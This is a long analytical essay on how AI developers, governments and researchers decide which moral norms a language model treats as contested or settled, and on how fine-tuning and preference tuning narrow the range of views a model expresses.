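Daniel Hallin, an American media scholar, divided the subjects of news into three spheres in *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), his study of American coverage of Vietnam. He described how reporters treat each sphere but did not recommend the practice. In the sphere of consensus, journalists feel free to celebrate shared values and see no need to quote an opponent. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, they aim for objectivity and balance. The sphere of deviance contains people and views that journalists and mainstream politicians consider unworthy of a hearing, and reporters ignore or expose them.

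Journalists therefore practise neutrality only in the middle sphere. Hallin found that politicians did much to move the boundaries during the war. As leaders in Washington divided over the war, doubts about it entered the sphere of legitimate controversy, and coverage became more critical. Used to test whether a norm is contested, his scheme measures disagreement among people with power. A norm that millions reject may stay in the sphere of consensus if no senior politician speaks for them.

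### Two norms under five rules

All these rules would class assisted dying in Britain as contested. Hundreds of members of Parliament voted on each side, philosophers defend both positions, and the press reports both. For norms like this, a developer hardly needs to choose between the rules. The choice matters for same-sex marriage in the United States, and just as much for the norm that eating meat is acceptable, which few people think of as disputed.

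| Rule | Legal same-sex marriage | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: do sizeable groups disagree? | Contested | Settled in favour |
| Epistemic: do contrary views survive scrutiny? | Settled in favour, if Hand is right about the arguments | Contested |
| Political: do public values decide it? | Settled in favour, on the Supreme Court's reading | Contested |
| Hess and McAvoy: is it open in politics? | Nearly settled by 2022, perhaps tipping back | Settled, though the treatment of farm animals is open |
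| Hallin: how do journalists treat it? | Mostly consensus, with controversy when someone challenges the law | Consensus |

The behavioural and epistemic criteria give opposite results for both norms. About a third of Americans do not support same-sex marriage, whereas only about one in twenty reported being vegetarian or vegan in a 2023 Gallup poll, and some of those have no moral objection to meat. Yet many experts support the philosophical case against eating animals, which Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards eating meat, and around 45 per cent favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet. This division doesn't prove that both views are consistent with reason, but it is hard to see how a teacher could call the question settled on the strength of the arguments.

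Under the political criterion, same-sex marriage is settled as a legal question but open as a religious one. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the Supreme Court held that equal protection and due process require states to let same-sex couples marry, but a church is still free to teach that such marriages are sinful. Public values of this kind concern relations between citizens and offer little guidance on animals, so whether to eat meat remains contested.

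Political opposition has kept the question of same-sex marriage from being entirely settled. In June 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for *Obergefell* to be overturned. Kim Davis, a former county clerk in Kentucky who had refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, but that November the Court declined to hear her appeal. Together with the fall in Republican support that Gallup recorded, these events might show that the issue is becoming contested again, or only that the losing side has not given up.

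### OpenAI's line

AI developers have also written their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) gives models different instructions for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should state clearly that "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. Where there is no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing perspective, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

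These instructions combine several of the teachers' rules. Appealing to human rights is a version of the political criterion, and asking whether an opposing perspective is valid comes close to Hand's epistemic one. Where a topic has several sides, OpenAI tells the model to give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", which combines a behavioural test with an epistemic one. This does no harm for many topics, but for meat the two tests give different results, and OpenAI does not specify which should prevail.

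Human rights are a less definite boundary than the examples of genocide and slavery suggest. The US Supreme Court treats marriage as a fundamental right that states may not deny to same-sex couples. The European Court of Human Rights has held that countries must give same-sex couples some form of legal recognition but need not let them marry. A model that followed the American court would condemn a ban on same-sex marriage as a violation, while one that followed the European court would treat the ban as a moral question on which it takes no stance.

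OpenAI draws much of the line between contested and settled norms in worked examples, which accompany its rules and show a good answer beside a bad one. In one example, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and the model should reply that it absolutely is. OpenAI marks an answer that dwells on the nation's unfulfilled ideals as a violation, because it implies there is a correct way to celebrate. In another, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The model should give the merits of both, and a reply that presses the ethical case for adoption counts as too moralistic. An animal-welfare campaigner would say that this rules against one side. OpenAI concedes something like this when it writes that its approach may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

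Objectivity is a default that users and developers can change. A business that builds a product on the model may instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and its customers may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) mentions the company's commitment never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

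OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025, adding principles for users under 18, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human values well enough to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Objectivity remains the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This is mostly unchanged from the 2025 rules, under which only an explicit instruction could override that default.

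On moral questions the changes also seem small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because it would be substituting its own judgement for people's. A model that follows this guidance should not tell a British patient that assisted dying is right because the world is heading towards it, which is what the sponsor of the defeated bill predicted.

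The treatment of social norms has changed more. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which summarised the first version of the document, described respecting social norms and the law as a way for the model to "reflect well on OpenAI". By October 2025, the model was also meant to describe social norms when a user raised a moral question. The 2026 version adds a default on *following* relevant social norms. Newsroom America places social and professional norms under the value of care, alongside attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

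A model can describe the norms of two opposed groups in one answer, but it can't always follow both. The new default is probably meant for everyday conduct, such as how to word a condolence note or treat a colleague's draft, and most of the norms involved are settled. But a model drafting a wedding announcement or a school policy on pronouns will encounter norms that the people affected disagree about, and "relevant" then has to mean relevant to someone in particular. Examples could show whose norms to follow, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have answers that are already obvious on several grounds, so they teach little about difficult cases.

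### Anthropic's line

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a long document that it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current approach in January, describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes what Claude does. Compared with OpenAI, which relies on ranked rules, Anthropic relies more on explanation and leaves more to the model's judgement.

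Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude's role in political disputes to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose work requires serving every side. By default, Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of views, give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold. Businesses that use Claude can adjust these defaults. The document also notes that Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, so Claude can answer a question about why Catholics oppose assisted dying without judging whether they are right.

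This reticence applies mainly where reasonable and informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. This test resembles the epistemic criterion, but it applies to the people who disagree, as Rawls's does, whereas Hand's applies to their views. It would therefore leave more norms contested than Hand's test would. Finnis, for example, is plainly reasonable and informed, whether or not his argument about homosexuality is sound.

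Anthropic's test for whether a norm is settled is closer to counting how many people agree with it. Anthropic wants Claude to have a strong default of respecting basic values that most humans share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. Where ethical traditions conflict, Claude should give special weight to the strands that favour cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. That weighting is a moral position, though many people would accept it as a reasonable way to run a shared service. It suits a liberal better than a believer who thinks that compromise on a grave wrong is itself wrong.

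### The people who wrote the rules

Staff at the companies drew both lines. OpenAI says that any employee can comment or propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that representatives of many departments, including research, policy, legal and communications, approve the final version. The company also invites feedback from the public, and when it released the 2026 version it asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

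OpenAI says it gives the model rules, instead of letting it work out what is good for society, because the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the same essay, OpenAI observes that models often work where no morally correct answer exists "upon which everyone can agree". The observation is true, but it conflates agreement with correctness. OpenAI also still adjudicates morality when it decides which norms are contested and which are settled. Hardly anyone would dispute classifying euthanasia as contested and slavery as settled, but each further example requires another judgment.

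Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing to Claude's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz complains that the text does not establish who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. He accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since Anthropic will need to revise it as it learns. But a user who wants to know why Claude treats one norm as contested and another as settled has no procedure to inspect.

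Conservatives have asked about the drafters. In October, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) introduced readers of the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, to the ethicists who shape Claude's values. The headline quotation would alarm someone who believes in a fixed moral law, but it doesn't show how its speaker would judge any particular norm. Someone can doubt that morality is objective and still condemn slavery without hesitation, and believers in objective moral truth disagree about assisted dying. A drafter's theory of ethics matters less than their judgments about particular norms and how many colleagues would challenge those judgments.

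Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish documents like these, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. Teachers have more guidance, including a literature and, in many countries, a law.

### Governments that draw the line

In England and Wales, the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way. Guidance for England in 2022 added that some principles, such as opposition to racism, are shared by society and don't need balancing. In effect, ministers had adopted the political criterion and listed public values to go with it.

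The United States government applied a similar idea to AI on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

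Trump's order condemns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma that threatens reliable AI. It lists ideas associated with DEI, including unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism", and gives examples of faulty model outputs. According to the order, one model answered that a user should not "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 rules include almost the same case and instruct the model to reply that misgendering one person to prevent a nuclear war would be acceptable.

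All the order's examples of ideological judgements come from one side, though a supporter can point out that its neutrality principle bars every such judgement, including conservative ones, and that DEI is only an example. Americans' views on whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains differ by party, so both questions are contested by the behavioural criterion. A developer reading the order for guidance would learn much more about the risk of affirming these ideas than about the risk of denying them.

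The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that is milder than the order's rhetoric. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documentation, such as a summary of the model's training and limits and its acceptable-use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing procedures. It did not list contested questions with approved answers, so agencies and their suppliers must decide where the line falls for any particular norm. A company may sell the public a model that breaks the principles, but a company that sells the same model to the public and the government has a reason to make it comply. The policy rests on an executive order, not a statute, so any president can withdraw it.

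China's government does not claim to be neutral. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve of these, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

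A technical standard from February 2024 turned these values into tests. Each provider has to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A model that refused every sensitive question would fail the second test, so the provider has to teach it which questions about the political system have an acceptable answer.

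Under these rules a norm is settled if the state has settled it, no matter how many citizens disagree or how good their arguments are. The American order is far less restrictive, since it applies only to government purchases and lets users ask for any viewpoint. In both countries, however, officials decided which ideas to name.

### Has whoever draws the line already taken a side?

People who disagree about a norm often disagree about whether it is still up for debate. In a 2004 article, Hess described teachers who declined to treat a question as controversial because they were sure it had a right answer, and others who avoided the question or tried to balance it. Two such teachers in the same school could each accuse the other of bias. Users could also fairly accuse Claude or ChatGPT of taking a side on same-sex marriage, even when it states no opinion on the subject. If it tells a Southern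 Baptist that the question is settled, it implies that his side has lost, and if it gives a married gay couple a balanced answer on whether their marriage should be legal, it implies that their marriage is a fit subject for debate.

The BBC faced this question in 2019. President Trump had told four American congresswomen to "go back" to the countries they came from, although three of them were born in the United States. The presenter Naga Munchetty said on air that such language was embedded in racism. The BBC's complaints unit ruled that she had gone too far in criticising his motives, but after a public outcry the director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the ruling. Hardly anyone involved defended racism, but they disagreed about whether calling a particular remark racist was a settled matter or a political opinion, and an executive had to decide.

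A headcount still requires such decisions, because somebody has to choose whom to count. By Gallup's 2026 figures, same-sex marriage is close to settled among Democrats and contested among Republicans. Headcounts have also given morally bad verdicts. In the United States of 1850, slavery was contested by the behavioural criterion, and the political criterion was no better, because the Constitution protected slavery at the time. Only the epistemic criterion could have given the right verdict, and only if the people applying it were not among the many educated Americans who thought the arguments for slavery were sound.

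Those who defend drawing a line reply that a model cannot avoid it. If a company instructs its model to treat every moral question as open, then the model, when asked whether slavery should be legal, has to give the case for and against, which implies that a sensible person might take either side. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem either, and OpenAI itself argues that avoiding a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Treating every question as open could also lead users to believe that there is a live debate about slavery when there isn't one, a fault that journalists call false balance.

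The reply works against anyone who wants no line between contested and settled norms. It does less for a company defending a particular line, because agreement about slavery doesn't help decide whether same-sex marriage is contested or settled. *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), by Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith, suggests a way to make the placement of the line matter less. In "soft-directive" teaching, a teacher tells the class which view seems better supported, gives the reasons, treats the opposing case fairly and leaves pupils free to reject that view.

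That works better for a teacher than it would for a model. A teacher's thirty pupils will have other teachers, and their parents can complain to the school. OpenAI says it reaches hundreds of millions of people, and a model that nudged them all in the same direction, even slightly, could shift the opinions that surveys later measure. A company that is unsure whether a norm is settled therefore has a stronger reason than a teacher to treat it as contested, even if that annoys people who are certain it is settled.

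Companies also need a rule for when to reclassify a norm from contested to settled, or back. Someone who judged same-sex marriage in the United States by headcount would have called it contested in 2010, might have called it nearly settled in 2022, when majorities of both parties were in favour, and would have had to reconsider by 2026. Hand would not have reclassified it in those years, because no new argument had appeared.

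## What does a model learn when the people it learns from disagree?

A company that has classified a norm as contested still has to train its model on text and ratings from people who disagree about it. Pre-training preserves much of this disagreement, but fine-tuning the model into a chat assistant can remove most of it, even when nobody at the company has decided which side is right.

### Predicting the next word

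Suppose many sentences in a body of text begin "Helping a dying patient to end her life is", and 60 per cent of them continue with "acceptable" and 40 per cent with "wrong". If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of p and "wrong" the remainder, its average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when p is exactly 0.6. It rises to 1.58 when p is 0.98, because the penalty is large whenever the next word is "wrong". Pre-training therefore rewards a model for reproducing the split in its text.

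In a bishop's letter about assisted dying, "wrong" is a much more likely word than "acceptable", while the reverse is true in a humanist newsletter. A model predicts better if it picks up clues about the writer, so it learns what different kinds of people tend to say. A base model, which has had only pre-training, gives no single answer about assisted dying and can continue in either voice, depending on how the text begins.

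A model learns how common each view is in its training text, which may be far from how common it is in the population. The text can include thousands of posts from someone who writes on forums every day and nothing from someone who never writes online.

### Imitating approved answers

Before any rater compares two answers, developers usually train the base model to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The penalty works as it does in pre-training, but the examples typically pair each question with one approved answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the penalty is then lowest when the model gives that answer every time. If all the examples on assisted dying endorse it, the model learns to endorse it, and if they all set out both sides, the model learns to do that instead.

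Supervised fine-tuning may remove more disagreement than tuning on raters' preferences does. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared models' answers with those people gave to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Answers from an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 varied more than people's, and answers from every tuned model varied less. In Tulu, a model family that can be tested stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning removed about half the variation, while accuracy at predicting people's answers rose by less than one percentage point. Preference tuning then restored a little of the variation. This result covers only one model family and one survey, but it is a reason to doubt that the mathematics of preference tuning explains all of the loss.

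### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

The standard method of preference tuning turns raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score, r, for each answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If 60 per cent prefer A, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examined where this procedure leads. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of preference tuning.) If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result is:

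odds of A over B after tuning = odds before tuning × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If a model starts with equal odds of choosing A or B, a weight of 1 changes the odds to e^0.41, or 1.5 to 1, so the model chooses A 60 per cent of the time and matches the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large. The odds become 1.5 to the power of ten, about 58 to 1, and the model chooses A about 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred B.

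The table gives the share of A answers for other splits, again starting from equal odds.

| Raters who prefer A | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, even a 51 per cent majority makes the model choose A every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority views "preference collapse".

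Equal starting odds are a simplification. If the model began by choosing A only 20 per cent of the time, a heavy penalty with a weight of 1 would preserve most of that lean, raising the figure to just 27 per cent even though 60 per cent of raters prefer A. A light penalty with a weight of 0.1 would exaggerate the raters' majority, taking the figure to 94 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting odds between pairs of answers were usually extreme in the two small models they checked, possibly because any exact wording becomes less probable as an answer gets longer. The distortion remains even when the scores represent the raters perfectly.

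Developers often want a model to exaggerate a majority. If 60 per cent of raters recognise the correct answer to a hard chemistry question, users are better off with a model that gives it 98 per cent of the time. But training exaggerates the majority in the same way whether the other 40 per cent made a mistake or hold a different moral view, for example about assisted dying or which jokes are offensive. The developer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a split comes from error or moral disagreement.

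Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the best possible model reproduces the raters' shares exactly. Their first version made one small model write near-gibberish, because it also rewarded variety among meaningless strings. A version restricted to plausible text reduced the mismatch with the raters' scores by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in another. Matching shares still makes the raters the reference population. Developers might also want a model to cover the range of reasonable views or adopt a view on request.

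### Pooled ratings as an election

Raters differ in religion, income and political party, but the scoring model usually receives only the question and the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that when a developer pools ratings without it, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

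Suppose 100 raters rank three answers about assisted dying. Answer A endorses it, B sets out both sides, and C declines to discuss it. Fifty-five raters support assisted dying and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 oppose it and rank them B, C, A, because they prefer silence to an endorsement. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, A gets 110 points, B gets 145, and C gets 45. B wins, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to both other answers.

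Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these raters puts B ahead of A by about 0.53. With equal starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the tuned model would choose B more than 99 per cent of the time. If the developer had left C out, A would have led B by 0.20 and the model would have chosen A about 88 per cent of the time. Every rater ranks C below B, yet including C reverses the result, so whoever selects the answers for comparison can influence which one wins.

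Pooling is therefore a voting rule, and a developer who pools ratings has chosen it, knowingly or not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that every objective of this kind implicitly defines a way of making collective decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer could instead use the same comparisons to follow the majority in each pair.

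Borda's result is not obviously worse here. Every rater ranks B first or second, and many people would think a balanced answer suits a contested norm better than a narrow majority's endorsement. The rule looks less attractive in the paper's example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from well-off families. Those students prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students lose far more than the others gain, but a rater's choice between two answers does not record how much the choice matters. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. It also warns that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

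Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of the 55 supporters falsely placed C above B, B would fall to 109 points and A would win with 110. Paid raters have little reason to organise like this, but campaigners might do so if a company collected ratings from the public.

The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often. But developers draw many pairs from the model's current answers, so some pairs come up much more often than others, and the real procedure only approximates a Borda count. Raters may also work from a company's written rules, like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish. They might then agree that a balanced answer follows the rules while disagreeing completely about assisted dying. In that case, the choice of rule matters more than the method of counting.

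A developer can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a scoring model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The content of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness group and 77 per cent for the harmlessness group, but only 53 per cent for both groups combined. A drop like that shows that the ratings depend on something missing from the data.

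### Can the model still argue the other side?

A one-sided default would matter less if users could always get the opposing view by asking for it. Dierking and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as putting individual choice first or putting the group first. They trained copies of each model to favour only one side and tested them on new questions throughout.

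The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. With further training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option the opposing view called for; outright refusal was much rarer.

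A little extra training on matching options to viewpoints repaired the damage, raising Llama's success at following either side from near zero to over 90 per cent while leaving its default mostly the same. The ability also lasted longer when models wrote freely than when they picked from two options. Companies train on many goals at once, so their assistants have probably lost less of it than these models did. But Anthropic wants Claude to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and this experiment suggests that such an ability needs its own test, because a model can lose it while its ordinary answers look fine.

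### Dilemmas that divide people

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on real moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Users there describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, for instance by refusing to pay for a brother's graduate degree. Models may have memorised such posts, and they tend to side with the narrator, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each story in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2 per cent that no longer resembled forum posts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, about 32 for each.

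Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The average gap between the models' and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 23 to 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 29 to 33 for Anthropic's and 31 to 34 for the rest. Mixing answers from all the models reduced the gap to 22 points. Instructing a model to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders left its gap at 29.

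The gap between the models' verdicts and the commenters' was small when at least 90 per cent of commenters were on one side, but it reached about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the mixture when commenters split almost evenly. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always repeated the majority's verdict would be 5 points out when 95 per cent of people agreed and 45 points out when 55 per cent did. The models often did repeat a single verdict in close cases, so the result is better evidence that tuned models give one answer to divided questions than that they understand hard dilemmas less well.

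Russo and colleagues also sorted people's and models' reasons into 60 values. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent. Nine values appeared in both top-ten lists. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. People appealed more often than models to inclusivity, communication and child welfare. The software that extracted the values may detect standard moral vocabulary more easily in a model's tidy paragraph than in a forum comment, so the true difference could be smaller, though this is unlikely to explain the whole 46-point gap.

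Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, leaves the model unchanged. For each topic, they estimated how often people appeal to each value. Before each request for a verdict, they drew a set of values at random according to those frequencies and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and in the most divided cases from 31 to 5. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, it fell from 24 to 11. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3 per cent.

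This method matches the crowd's judgments by sampling at random, so someone who asks once about a close case gets a single verdict, and whether it is "acceptable" depends partly on chance. The researchers also tried a version that merges several sets of values into one answer. On a seven-point scale, 100 participants rated it more pluralistic than an ordinary answer (4.46 against 4.11), but they preferred it overall by only 51.6 to 48.4 per cent.

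Reddit commenters are also an unusual reference population. They write in English, mostly from a Western point of view, and they enjoy judging strangers in public. Unlike survey respondents, they can read one another's replies before posting. The dilemmas concern family, friends and work, so the findings may not apply to abortion or assisted dying, on which many people already have a settled position. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

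Reddit, too, is made up of different populations. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models descriptions of 6,919 Reddit communities and asked which of about four replies each community would like best. The most accurate model was right 40 per cent of the time. Predicting how a community's support was spread across the replies was even harder, and models were less accurate for small communities than for popular ones.

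### Whose views do tuned models match?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for this research. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that a model spreads its answers over the options exactly as the group does. These are the scores for an untuned OpenAI model and a tuned one:

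| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In the study, tuning made the model a worse match for every group in the table, including liberals. The tuned model usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, and no large group of people is that united. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, for example, more uniformly than Democrats' answers did. People often cite the study as showing that tuning moved models towards liberal, educated and well-off Americans. That is true in relative terms, since the untuned model matched moderates best and the tuned one matched liberals best. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion the model was closer to conservatives.

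The raters may be part of the explanation. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups whose opinions every model matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm the link because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models.

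Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied norms rather than opinions in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* They gave 11 tuned models 400 rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to mislead people about your health", and asked what share of people would agree with each. They compared the models' answers with those of 100 Americans who had answered the same question in 2019 and 2020. Nine models gave answers closest to those of people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people in their thirties. By income, eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three to those earning under $30,000. There was no clear pattern by gender, with six models closest to women and five to men.

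The age result is suggestive, though only 11 of the 100 people were 50 or older. The income result is weaker, because only 15 people were in the band that most models matched and no model was closest to those earning more. The question asked what other people think, which Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. A model that matches young adults on this question gives similar answers about what others think, but its moral advice may differ from theirs.

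Later work has mostly confirmed that tuning makes models less like a population, and has complicated the question of which population. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned versions answer 59 Pew questions on economic issues as if they were survey participants. The base models were closer to the real distribution of answers in every comparison, though on one of the two measures they often did no better than spreading answers evenly over the options. When playing members of particular groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, base models shrank the real differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. A tuned model playing a Republican is therefore likely to exaggerate how Republicans differ from other groups. But the tuned versions were generally better when asked directly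 what share of people would choose each answer.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training similarly made models match human behaviour less well, across model families and sizes. In successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family, the base models became more like people, but the gap between the base and tuned versions widened. These tests covered behaviour in general, so they are only indirect evidence about norms.

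The main exception is *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which followed OLMo 2, a small open model, through each stage of tuning. The model's answers came to match people's less closely on two sets of survey questions, including the Pew set that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled, but more closely on the World Values Survey. The paper suggests that the tuning data may have been closer to the views of people in that international survey. If so, the same training moved the model away from one population and towards another.

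## Does updating a model's norms mean siding with one group?

Nobody seems to have intended OLMo 2's shift from one population towards another. A norm update, by contrast, is a deliberate change to which norms a model's answers express or follow, so somebody has to choose its direction. A critic could argue that this always means choosing a group:

1. On a contested norm, sizeable groups within one society give different answers.
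2. A model that receives a question about the norm has to express something, and what it expresses will be closer to some groups' answers than to others'.
3. Any change to what it expresses brings it nearer to one group.
4. Therefore every norm update takes a side.

Step 1 is true by definition, but it covers only contested norms, while the conclusion covers every norm update. If a model trained on old text treated disapproval of interracial marriage as one respectable opinion among several, correcting it would go against only the few people who still disapprove. The conclusion should therefore be limited to contested norms.

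Step 2 is mostly right, even for a model that declines to answer or presents both sides. A balanced answer on same-sex marriage is closest to the view of people who think the question is open, who include both supporters and opponents. Favouring their view is less partial than endorsing one side.

Step 3 is false as it stands. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 87 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans supported same-sex marriage. If a model endorses it 99 per cent of the time, an update that lowers this to 87 per cent brings the model 12 points closer to both parties. Lowering it further, towards 37 per cent, would bring the model closer to Republicans but move it away from Democrats. Tuned models do sometimes fall outside the range of the groups' views, as OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did on approval of Joe Biden. A company can also improve how a model explains the Catholic objection to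 assisted dying without changing how much the model agrees with it.

Step 4 assumes that moving nearer to a group is the same as siding with it. When a referee reverses a mistaken decision, one team benefits, but few people would call the referee biased for that. Whether the company took sides also depends on its aims and reasons. Political philosophers have distinguished these considerations in a long debate about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life.

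### Neutral in aim, in justification or in effect

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it does not design its institutions to favour any religious or moral doctrine. It is neutral in effect only if its institutions do not help some doctrines gain followers at the expense of others. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, because even a just constitution influences which ways of life survive.

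Under Joseph Raz's demanding definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), acting neutrally between two parties means helping or hindering them equally. Raz did not think governments should be neutral about how people live. As a perfectionist, he held that the state may promote valuable ways of life. In *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka distinguished neutrality of consequences from neutrality of justification, which requires only that the state's reasons do not rank one way of life above another. For example, freedom of worship lets some religions grow while others shrink, but a government can defend it without claiming that any religion is better than another.

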